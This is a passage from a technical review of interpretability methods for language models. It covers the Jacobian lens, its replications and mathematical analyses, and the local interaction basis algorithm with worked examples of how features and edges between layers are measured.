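Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector simply overlapped with the vector for "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some of the prompts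 he looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well, so overlap may explain some cases.

A second version of the experiment tested whether the swap depends on the J-space or works equally well with any direction for "spider". For each of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the hidden concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over other prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the plain token vectors did (60%). Swapping the remainder, which holds most of the variance, worked in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space weights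 at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space at later layers.

This is strong evidence that a small set of directions with little variance can carry much of a computation, and a method that ranks directions by variance could easily discard them. But the success rates apply to favourable cases. All 50 hidden concepts in the first experiment were single tokens, and swaps fail much more often for concepts that take several tokens to write. A broader test replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

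In *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner tested the J-lens on much smaller models. It ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This conflicts less with the original work than the title suggests, because in Claude the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at matching the next-token prediction. It was the best at recovering known intermediate concepts, which the post does not test. But in GPT-2 the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens up to five positions ahead, which should have suited it better than the next token.

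### What a mean removes and a second moment keeps

Gurnee and colleagues average in order to separate a concept's general tendency to be spoken from the particular use one context makes of it. This also removes effects that are strong everywhere but differ from context to context. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and its Jacobian is $J_1$ in half of all contexts and $J_2$ in the other half:

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12(J_1+J_2)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

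The second direction affects the output at full strength in every context, but the effect averages to zero because its sign flips. If the sign flipped in only a fraction $p$ of contexts, the mean effect would be $1-2p$ times the full effect.

Averaging $J^{\top}J$ instead avoids the cancellation. Both $J_1^{\top}J_1$ and $J_2^{\top}J_2$ are the identity, so their mean is the identity too, and both directions survive. For any unit direction $v$, the two averages are related by

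$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Jv\rVert^2=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[J]\,v\big\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\big\lVert(J-\mathbb{E}[J])\,v\big\rVert^2.$$

The left side, which equals $v^{\top}\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]\,v$, is the average squared size of the effect. The first term on the right is the part the mean Jacobian keeps, and the second is the variation between contexts. For the second direction in the example, the equation becomes $1=0+1$.

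The second moment has its own drawback, because it discards information about which output each input direction affects. If $J_2$ were a rotation by 90 degrees, $J_2^{\top}J_2$ would still be the identity, even though every direction would now affect a different output. Multiplying $\mathbb{E}[J^{\top}J]$ by the unembedding matrix therefore can't give words, so the J-lens has to use the mean. The local interaction basis and its variant for the final layer, the global interaction basis, use the second moment because they only have to identify which input directions matter.

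A mean Jacobian can also have quite different singular values from the matrices being averaged. The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ each have one strong and one weak direction, but their mean is $\mathrm{diag}(1.5,1.5)$, which stretches every direction equally. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a many-dimensional version of this example in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They also computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models, from the middle of the network to near its end. When plotted, the singular values of the mean Jacobian visibly differed from those of the individual Jacobians. The low effective ranks that other researchers found at single inputs therefore don't necessarily hold for the mean Jacobian.

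### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

Ostrow and colleagues ask which directions survive the averaging. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a token at the chosen layer to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later, let $G_c$ be its average over the lags $\tau$, and let $J$ be the average of $G_c$ over contexts. (They start at a lag of one token, so their version leaves out the effect of a token on its own position.) For a unit direction $v$, they define three quantities:

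$$a(v)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert,\qquad \rho_\tau(v)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_cv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert},\qquad \rho_c(v)=\frac{\lVert Jv\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_cv\rVert}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later token, and falls towards 0 if it changes so quickly that it cancels out. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures the same kind of agreement between contexts. Multiplying the three leaves only $\lVert Jv\rVert$, so the leading singular value of the lens matrix is

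$$\sigma_1(J)=\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Each further singular value is the maximum of the same product over directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Suppose one direction has an effect of size 3 that flips sign in 40% of contexts, and another has an effect of size 1 that never changes. The first has a context coherence of 0.2 and a product of 0.6, so the lens ranks it below the second, whose product is 1. The second moment would rank the first direction higher, with a value of 9 compared to 1.

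The J-lens vectors are not singular vectors, but they are built from them. If $J=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}$, then

$$j_c=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^{\top}w_c)\,v_i,$$

so every token's vector is a mixture of the input directions $v_i$, with the coherent ones weighted up.

None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues conclude that the selected directions may explain any share of the variance, from almost none to almost all, and prove it with a sign-flipping example much like the one above. In that example, the mean Jacobian selects only the first direction. If the activations have variance 0.01 along this direction and 1 along the other, it explains about 1% of the total. Swapping the two variances raises this to about 99% without changing either Jacobian. This result is consistent with the finding that the J-space holds less than a tenth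 of the variance, but doesn't explain it, since the result is equally consistent with any other share.

The formula for $\sigma_1$ is true by construction, because the denominators cancel, but whether the three factors can be predicted from knowledge of a task needs testing. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. Variables that kept their state for longer should have a larger magnitude, and faster-moving ones a lower lag coherence. To vary the context coherence, they added a key that sometimes inverted the displayed state, much as a prompt announcing that "today is opposite day" would change how the model should take every later statement. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order, except at one layer of one training run in the tests of lag coherence. Context coherence fitted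 the predictions less well. For a variable whose display was inverted half the time, an optimal predictor has a context coherence of zero, but the transformers' was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues tested these predictions only on toy models, so nobody yet knows how much each factor contributes to the ranking in a model like Claude.

### Short horizons

The formula for $J_\ell$ weights all pairs of positions equally, but some pairs contribute much more than others. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of the pairs held most of the total. In some of these pairs, the target was the source token itself or one close to it, which they call the short horizon. The rest involved a few particular tokens that either influenced many later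 positions or received influence from many earlier ones. These two groups therefore dominate the average, even though it covers all later positions.

They then built lenses from only the largest pairs. Their main score is the number of layer-position combinations where a known intermediate concept appears among the lens's top ten tokens. Averaged over six tasks, the score was 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens, 22.1 with the top 20% of pairs, 22.0 with the top 10%, and 16.5 with the top 1%. With the top 20%, the score rose from 40.1 to 48.4 on multilingual prompts but fell slightly on two-hop questions.

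Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the two groups. Using only each token's effect on its own position gave a score of 17.1, and excluding those effects gave 15.0. Each part alone therefore recovers most of the concepts, and the distinction between short horizons and special positions is less clean than it appears in the plots. These results come from one model and 200 prompts, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

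Some of the special positions may also be artefacts. Transformers often produce unusually large activations at the first tokens of a text. In the failed replication on GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, which was still far behind the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from excluding early positions in Claude, so the problem may depend on the model.

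Yan and colleagues also relate the mean Jacobian to ordinary regression. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and the output is a smooth function $f(h)$, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

which is the slope of the best linear fit from $h$ to the output. They found that the errors of this approximation shrink towards the end of the network, and offer this as a reason why the lens fails in early layers. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few enormous values. There is a second problem, which is that the final layer depends on the activations at other tokens as well as on $h$. Earlier tokens influence both $h$ and the output, so a regression picks up correlations that no change to $h$ would produce.

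The tuned lens is also a fitted linear map, and in Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons it tended to output the final answer from early layers onwards without showing the intermediate concepts. Nanda's explanation is that a regression predicts everything the model will go on to compute from a thought, while a derivative measures the effect of making that thought very slightly stronger with nothing else changed.

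### Why the lens gives no graph between layers

The J-lens connects each layer to the output. A graph of the network's computation would also need edges between the features of one layer and those of the next. These can't be recovered from the lens matrices, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Suppose two successive layers have the same Jacobian as each other in every context, $J_1$ in half of the contexts and $J_2$ in the other half. The second layer cancels any sign flip from the first, so the Jacobian across both layers is always the identity, and so is its average. Multiplying the two layers' separate averages instead gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$, as if the second direction had no effect on the output.

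Limiting an activation to 25 J-lens vectors also doesn't keep the number of connections low. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP layer responds to J-lens vectors, and found that in the middle layers the response was about ten times as strong as for random directions. But this measurement gives only one total per vector, so it doesn't show which features of the next layer respond. Nanda classes the J-lens as a method for finding a model's variables rather than the circuits that compute them. For example, the swap experiment shows that the model uses "spider" to reach "8", but not which features in the layers between turn one into the other.

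## Building the local interaction basis

A graph of a network's computation needs features at every layer that each connect to only a few features in the next. The local interaction basis (LIB) is an attempt to compute such features by applying PCA to a layer's activations and then SVD to its Jacobians to the next layer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, presented it in two companion papers in May 2024. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory, and *The Local Interaction Basis* describes the algorithm and reports its tests.

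### Parameters that can change without changing the function

Many different parameter settings give the same network function. In an attention head, for example, the weight matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through their product $W_OW_V$, so doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues call this kind of freedom "degeneracy" and argue that it hinders interpretability because the observed weights and activations are partly arbitrary. A description that stayed the same under all such parameter changes would contain only what matters for the function.

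To measure the freedom, they use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region of parameter space around the trained network where the loss stays below $\epsilon$. If the loss rises quadratically in $k$ directions and is flat in all the others, $V(\epsilon)$ grows as $\epsilon^{k/2}$. The exponent is the learning coefficient, and twice the exponent is the effective parameter count:

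$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon)=2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low count and that these solutions generalise better.

The standard theory needs two changes before it suits trained networks. Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a behavioral loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original. Otherwise, two different functions with the same training loss would count as equivalent. They also keep $\epsilon$ finite instead of letting it shrink to zero, because a trained network contains some noise that is not worth explaining. For example, if a single parameter $w$ has loss $0.01w^2+w^4$, both terms equal 0.0001 at $w=0.1$. The quartic term dominates when $\epsilon$ is much larger than 0.0001, giving an effective parameter count of ½, and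 the quadratic term dominates when $\epsilon$ is much smaller, giving a count of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the choice of $\epsilon$ as an open problem.

They identify three sources of degeneracy inside a network. To see where they come from, let $p=Wf$ be the vector that enters the next layer's nonlinear function and $y$ the network's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\,f_j .$$

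The effect of a weight is thus a gradient times an activation, and redundancy in either factor makes weights redundant.

**Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose a fixed combination of activations, $c^{\top}f(x)$, is zero on every input in the dataset. Then $(W+ac^{\top})f=Wf$ for any vector $a$, so the weights can change in as many independent directions as $W$ has rows without affecting the layer's output on the dataset. For instance, if two activations are always equal, adding 5 to a weight on the first and subtracting 5 from the matching weight on the second leaves the output unchanged. Such a change could still affect the output on new inputs that break the dependence. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, pushes the unused part of $W$ towards zero, so a trained network should largely ignore $c^{\top}f$ on new inputs too.

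**Linearly dependent gradients.** Suppose small movements of $p$ along some direction $r$ never change the output. Then adding $rb^{\top}$ to $W$ for any small vector $b$ doesn't change the output either, since this moves $p$ only along $r$. This freedom is less certain here, because zero gradients only guarantee that small changes have no effect. If a ReLU neuron is off on the whole dataset, small changes to its incoming weights do nothing, but a large change can switch it on.

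If two ReLU neurons fire on exactly the same inputs, one can replace their values with positive mixtures of the two and undo the mixing in the next weight matrix. A group of $m$ neurons synchronized in this way has $m^2$ free directions. Without synchronization there would be only $m$, because one can scale up each neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones. Something similar happens when two attention heads have the same attention pattern on all the data.

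### From redundant parameters to missing connections

Bushnaq and colleagues prove a limited link between degeneracy and sparse interactions. They show that for each degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or synchronized neurons in a dense ReLU network, at least one pair of features in adjacent layers can be disconnected. They assume that the dependencies hold exactly.

The proof goes through the network from input to output. If one neuron's activation is always a fixed linear combination of the others, one can add the right multiples of its outgoing weights to theirs and set its own to zero. This removes all of that neuron's outgoing connections without changing the next layer's input. For a group of $m$ synchronized neurons, one takes the square block of weights between them and $m$ neurons of the previous layer and changes coordinates by its inverse. The block becomes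 the identity, which leaves $m$ of its $m^2$ connections.

The toy layer from earlier, where $W$ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), illustrates the step for synchronized neurons. Suppose that for each input $x$ in the dataset, the two neurons are either both on or both off. In the new coordinates $W^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, each coordinate equals the corresponding component of $x$ when the neurons are on and zero when they are off, so the layer has two connections instead of four.

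The published proof has a gap. Bushnaq and colleagues move the change of coordinates inside the ReLU, which is generally valid only if the matrix has no negative entries, but $W^{-1}$ has two. The conclusion still holds if connections are measured by derivatives, because a derivative holds the on/off pattern fixed. However, both inputs still affect whether the pair is on, which the derivatives don't show.

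The result also doesn't cover dependent gradients or show what share of a real network's connections would disappear. Dependencies in real networks are only approximate, and Bushnaq and colleagues say their construction is awkward to extend to approximate dependencies. For practical use they propose the interaction basis, which the sparsity proof does not cover. It removes dependent activations and dependent gradients but does not account for synchronized neurons.

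### Approximating the curvature

The interaction basis starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the behavioral loss. For two weights in the same layer, its entry is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[f_jf_{j'}\sum_k\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_{i'}}\Big].$$

Eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are changes to the weights that have no effect to second order. Finding them directly is impractical because the Hessian has a row for every parameter in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make two independence assumptions. They treat each layer separately and replace the average of the product above with the product of two averages, one over activations and one over gradients. They can then diagonalize two much smaller matrices.

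The second assumption can be very inaccurate for a single neuron, because an input activation helps determine whether the neuron is on. Suppose the input activation is standard normal and the neuron fires only when that input exceeds 1. The average of the squared activation times the squared gradient is 0.40, while the product of their separate averages is 0.16.

Even so, the approximation can separate meaningful parts of a language model. It is a version of K-FAC, an established method for estimating curvature. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* to edit OLMo-2 7B. They estimated the two matrices from about 20 million tokens and kept only the weight directions with the highest curvature in three MLP layers. The share of memorized training passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.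 The edited model kept nearly all of its accuracy on logical reasoning tasks but only 66–74% on arithmetic. Truncating the ordinary SVD of the weights reduced recitation about as much, so the result doesn't show that curvature information is necessary to reduce it.

The experiment also shows that averaging over a dataset can understate the importance of some directions. Removing the low-curvature directions damaged arithmetic and recall. Merullo and colleagues explain that each memorized text depends strongly on its own directions, which hardly matter for other texts and so have low average curvature. The interaction basis ranks directions by a similar average. A direction with an effect of size 10 on one input in 10,000 has an average squared effect of 0.01, so it ranks below a direction with an effect of size 0.2 on every input, whose average is 0.04.

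### The algorithm

The curvature argument concerns weights, but the aim is a basis for activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore extend the gradients one step further back, through $W$. They then look for coordinates that diagonalize both the matrix of average products of activations and the matrix of average products of derivatives with respect to those activations. The local version uses derivatives of the next layer instead of the final output. For a network whose layers form a simple chain, the steps are as follows.

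1. Fold in the biases. Add a coordinate that always equals 1 to each activation vector and move the bias vector into the weight matrix as an extra column. A layer now returns zero when its input is zero, which the later measurement of edges requires, and subtracting the mean becomes a matrix multiplication.

2. Centre and whiten each layer. Let $H$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean. Compute the covariance matrix of $Hf$ and write it as $U^{\top}DU$, where the rows of $U$ are the principal directions and $D$ holds their variances. The whitened activations are
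$$\tilde f=(D^{1/2})^{+}U\,Hf.$$
The pseudoinverse, marked by $+$, divides each direction by its standard deviation and drops directions that have practically no variance. The covariance of $\tilde f$ is the identity.

3. Fix the features of the last layer. Here one centres and rotates but does not rescale, so $\hat f=UHf$. Rescaling would give an output direction that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot.

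4. Go back one layer and collect Jacobians. For every input $x$, compute the derivatives of the next layer's new features with respect to the current layer's whitened activations, and average their products:
$$J_{ij}(x)=\frac{\partial\hat f_i^{\,l+1}}{\partial\tilde f_j^{\,l}},\qquad M=\frac1n\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x).$$

5. Write $M=V^{\top}\Lambda V$, where the rows of $V$ are eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues. Rotate by $V$, drop directions whose eigenvalue is practically zero, and multiply each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. The constant coordinate stays out of both the rotation and the rescaling.

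6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the layer before, until the first layer in the graph is done.

The full change of basis for a layer is

$$\hat f=Cf,\qquad C=\Lambda^{1/2}\,V\,(D^{1/2})^{+}\,U\,H.$$

The order of the factors is worth checking when implementing this from the papers, because another line of the same derivation has $V$ before $\Lambda^{1/2}$, which would rescale the directions before rotating them. The exponents in the theory paper are also inconsistent. The public code library, *rib (LIB)*, contains four formulas for the basis. It recommends the one named "jacobian", which it describes as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

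The eigenvectors of $M$ are the right singular vectors of the matrix formed by stacking the Jacobians for all inputs vertically. LIB therefore uses the second moment of the Jacobians, not their mean.

Whitening comes first so that the second rotation can diagonalize $M$ without making the activations correlated again. Once the covariance is the identity, any rotation leaves it unchanged. Whitening also moves the information about variance into the Jacobian. Suppose two uncorrelated directions have separate effects on the next layer. One has a standard deviation of 10 and a derivative of 0.1, and the other has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a derivative of 4. In whitened units the derivatives are 1 and 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 4. PCA would rank the first direction higher, but LIB ranks the second higher. Each eigenvalue is the average squared effect on the next layer per unit of squared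 movement, where one unit is one standard deviation.

The final rescaling passes importance backwards from later layers to earlier ones. A feature that matters little to the layers after it has small values, so its derivatives with respect to the previous layer are also small. The previous layer's directions therefore get little credit for influencing that feature, and none for influencing a feature that the algorithm has dropped.

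In practice the algorithm drops very few directions. The theory suggests ignoring any direction below the noise level $\epsilon$, but the code's default cutoff for principal components is $10^{-15}$, which removes only directions that are unused up to rounding error. The other directions below $\epsilon$ stay in the basis but are ranked low.

### A worked example

Let a layer have two whitened activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the next layer's features be

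$$\hat f_1=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad \hat f_2=\min(x_1+x_2,\,0).$$

The sum is positive on half of the inputs and negative on the other half. The two Jacobians are

$$J_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Over the dataset, each input feature influences each output feature, so there are four edges. Both $J_a^{\top}J_a$ and $J_b^{\top}J_b$ have 1 in every entry, and so does their average:

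$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2, for the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and 0, for the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The algorithm drops the difference of the two activations because the next layer does not depend on it. The coordinate along the first direction is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and multiplying by $\sqrt2$ gives the new feature $x_1+x_2$. This feature has one edge to $\hat f_1$ and one to $\hat f_2$, which reduces the number of edges from four to two.

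PCA could not have found this feature, because the activations have the same variance in every direction and so PCA's choice of basis is arbitrary. The example is favourable to the method, since the simplification comes entirely from deleting an unused direction. When every direction is used, sparsity depends on the rotation alone, and the argument for the rotation is weaker.

### What the basis guarantees

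Bushnaq and colleagues prove that in a network with no nonlinear functions, LIB makes every connection between adjacent layers one-to-one with strength 1. The features at every layer are then the principal components of the output, traced back through the network.

With nonlinear functions, there is no such result. Bushnaq and colleagues call the SVD of the pooled Jacobians a guess at the best basis for the whole dataset, and it is easy to construct a case where the guess is wrong. Suppose that half of the inputs have the Jacobian $J_a$ and half have $J_b$, now with

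$$J_a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_b=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original coordinates there are two strong edges and one weak one. The average of $J^{\top}J$ is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.505&0.005\\0.005&0.505\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. In that basis $J_a$ has four non-zero entries, all of size 0.71. A small effect on half of the inputs has turned the axes by 45 degrees and doubled the number of strong edges.

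This happens because the eigenvalues, 0.51 and 0.50, are almost equal. When two directions matter equally, $M$ contains no information about how to separate them, so any rotation of the pair works equally well. Independent features of similar importance are therefore the hardest case for LIB, and the theory does not rule them out.

The basis does not depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for a hidden layer. If one multiplies the layer's activations by any invertible matrix and adjusts the next weights to compensate, the features in this basis stay the same up to sign, as long as no two eigenvalues of $M$ are equal. PCA lacks this property, because multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can completely change the principal components while leaving the network's function unchanged.

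A result from engineering also bounds the error from dropping directions. Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) had combined the same two kinds of matrix in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation of State and Gradient Covariance*, to replace computationally demanding simulations with small models. In some fluid flows, disturbances with little variance grow to dominate the flow, so a model built from the top principal components fails. The paper's method finds the same directions as LIB would for the same function but scales them differently. If a layer's activations are Gaussian, its error bound guarantees that the kept directions can predict the next layer's features with a mean squared error no larger than the sum of the dropped eigenvalues of $M$. Real activations are not Gaussian, but Otto and colleagues expect similar bounds to hold for many other distributions.

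LIB assumes there is no superposition. In their summary of the two papers, Bushnaq and colleagues say they wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and make a different bet from other researchers, many of whom were working on sparse dictionaries. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues later drop this assumption in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of rank-one matrices and allow more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. They compare this to an SVD with extra components that also accounts for later nonlinearities.

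### Adapting the algorithm to transformers

The algorithm assumes that each layer depends only on the one before it, but in a transformer the residual stream also carries information around the attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the transformer as a chain, without changing the function it computes, by joining all parallel activations into one long vector. Just before an MLP, for example, the vector contains both the residual stream and the normalized copy that the MLP takes as input. Each layer passes the residual stream along as part of its output.

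Layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on every coordinate, so treating it as a single step would connect every input to every output in the graph. With 768 dimensions, that makes up to 589,824 connections. Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation in two. The first part computes the variance and appends it to the vector as a separate feature, and the second uses that feature to rescale the rest. Each part needs only about 1,536 connections if its input and output use the same coordinates. The change of basis excludes the variance feature. Splitting the layer produces this sparsity, so PCA benefits from it as much as LIB does.

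Because attention links tokens, $M$ becomes a sum over pairs of positions in a sequence of $T$ tokens:

$$M_{jj'}=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_x\sum_{s,t}\sum_i\frac{\partial\hat f_{i,s}^{\,l+1}}{\partial\tilde f_{j,t}^{\,l}}\,\frac{\partial\hat f_{i,s}^{\,l+1}}{\partial\tilde f_{j',t}^{\,l}}.$$

At one backward pass for each output feature $i$ and position $s$, 768 features and 1,024 tokens take 786,432 passes for a single sequence.

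To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues use stochastic sources, a technique from physics. They give every output position a random sign $\phi_s$, equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and differentiate the signed sum $\sum_s\phi_s\hat f_{i,s}$ in one pass. Suppose a feature affects two positions with derivatives 3 and 1, so the sum of squares is 10. The squared signed sum is $4^2=16$ if the signs agree and $2^2=4$ if they differ, which averages to 10. In general, the cross terms average to zero, leaving the sum of squares. The example above now takes 768 passes per sequence.

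One random set of signs per sequence was enough. For MLP layers the result is exact, since there are no cross terms between tokens. For attention layers, the error was typically small compared to the error from using a limited number of sequences. For a fixed amount of computation, adding sequences is always better than adding sets of signs, because each new sequence provides new data as well as new signs. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried random signs for the feature index $i$, but the errors were large even with as many sets of signs as there were features, so they kept the full sum over $i$.

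Computing the Jacobians still takes up most of the compute. For GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters and 12 layers, Bushnaq and colleagues ran PCA on 51 million tokens but collected Jacobians on only 512,000. The Jacobian step took around 24 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs. TinyStories-1M, a model with 1 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, was small enough for them to collect Jacobians on 10 million tokens.

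A commenter on the summary of the two papers suggested that derivatives could understate the importance of some features in attention layers. The softmax function, which computes the attention weights, is almost flat when one token gets nearly all of the attention. A feature that decides which token gets it can then have a derivative close to zero, and LIB would rank it as unimportant. The reply was that measuring gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation gave qualitatively similar results, and that such a connection can carry at most one bit of information, though that bit may be important. The path test makes it less likely that flat softmaxes are the main problem, but any method that relies on derivatives at a single point has this weakness.

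### The global variant

The theory paper's version of the interaction basis uses Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one. *The Local Interaction Basis* calls this the global interaction basis. The steps are the same except that

$$M=\frac1n\sum_x\Big(\frac{\partial\hat f^{\,\text{final}}}{\partial\tilde f^{\,l}}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial\hat f^{\,\text{final}}}{\partial\tilde f^{\,l}}.$$

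The local and global versions can differ in which directions they treat as important. For example, a feature might pass through the next layer on half of the inputs, while the layer after that blocks it on exactly those inputs. The feature never reaches the output, so its global eigenvalue is zero. The local version averages over each layer separately, so it only captures that the feature passes the first layer half of the time and that the second layer responds to its input half of the time. If the feature has variance 1 and passes with derivative 1, its local eigenvalue is ¼, and it stays in the basis. The global version is therefore better at finding directions with no effect on the output, but the local version fits the goal of a sparse graph more closely because it aligns each layer with the features at the other end of its edges.

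Before whitening, the global matrix is known elsewhere in machine learning as the average gradient outer product. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) discusses the conjecture that in trained, fully connected networks it is nearly proportional to $W^{\top}W$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. Where this holds, the global matrix's leading eigenvectors are close to the right singular vectors of $W$, which one can compute without data. The global interaction basis would still differ from these vectors, because whitening accounts for how much the activations vary.

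Bushnaq and colleagues tried both variants on a modular addition transformer and on TinyStories-1M. They got similar results and focused on the local version because it takes less computation.

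## Measuring how strongly features in adjacent layers interact

The local interaction basis gives each layer a set of features but doesn't show which features in one layer influence which features in the next. Its Jacobians describe the effects of small changes around each input, whereas an edge between two features should measure how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one's actual value. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this contribution with integrated gradients, then test the edges by removing them. Both steps work for any basis or dictionary, so they can also be used to compare methods.

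### Attribution along a path

Let $F$ be the function that turns one layer's features $f^l$ into the next layer's. For an input $x$, the attribution of feature $i$ of the next layer to feature $j$ of the current one is

$$A_{ij}(x)=f_j^{\,l}(x)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z=\alpha f^l(x)}d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the whole activation grows in a straight line from zero to its actual value. The integral averages the derivative along that line.

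The averaging matters whenever features multiply each other, as when attention weights multiply values. Suppose a next-layer feature is $g(a,b)=ab$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 3, so the simpler method of multiplying gradient by activation assigns $3\times2=6$ to $a$. It also assigns $2\times3=6$ to $b$, for a total of 12, twice the actual output. Along the path, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so integrated gradients assigns $1.5\times2=3$ to $a$. It also assigns 3 to $b$, so the total matches the actual output of 6.

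In general, the attributions add up to $F_i(f^l)-F_i(0)$. This difference equals the feature's value only if the layer returns zero for zero input, so the LIB algorithm folds in the biases first.

Other paths from zero to the activation also give the right total but split it differently. If $a$ rises to 2 while $b$ is still zero, the product doesn't change, and $b$ gets all the credit when it rises afterwards. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post from 2024, defends the straight line with a list of axioms. One is completeness, which requires attributions to add up to the output. Another is that if we rotate the basis so that an axis points along the activation, that axis should get all the credit, because the other coordinates are zero. One commenter replied that we don't need completeness, and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, where the path starts.

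The rotation axiom also means that a single input can't reveal a good basis. Any activation has just one active feature in a basis that points along it, so the edges are trivially sparse, much as the SVD of a single Jacobian is. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore combine the attributions over $n$ inputs by taking the root mean square:

$$E_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2}.$$

As with the Jacobians, squaring keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. In a transformer, one adds up the attributions from all source tokens to a target token, then squares the sum and averages over target tokens and inputs. The random signs that made the Jacobian step computationally feasible also work here. The public code stores the squares without taking the root.

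A single derivative at the actual activation can replace the integral when the derivative is constant along the path. The derivative is exactly constant for a ReLU layer with its bias folded in, because scaling the whole input, including the constant coordinate that carries the bias, never switches a neuron on or off. For GELU, using a single derivative is only an approximation, which overshoots by 29% at an input of 1, as in the earlier example, but by only about 1% at an input of 3. Bushnaq and colleagues found it good enough to use throughout. Attention layers still need the integral.

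### Removing edges

Edge ablation tests how many of these connections the network needs. The procedure for one pair of layers is as follows.

1. Sort the edges by size, choose a number $k$, and keep the $k$ largest.

2. For each downstream feature $i$, set to zero every upstream feature that has no remaining edge to $i$. Run the part of the network between the two layers and save only the value of feature $i$.

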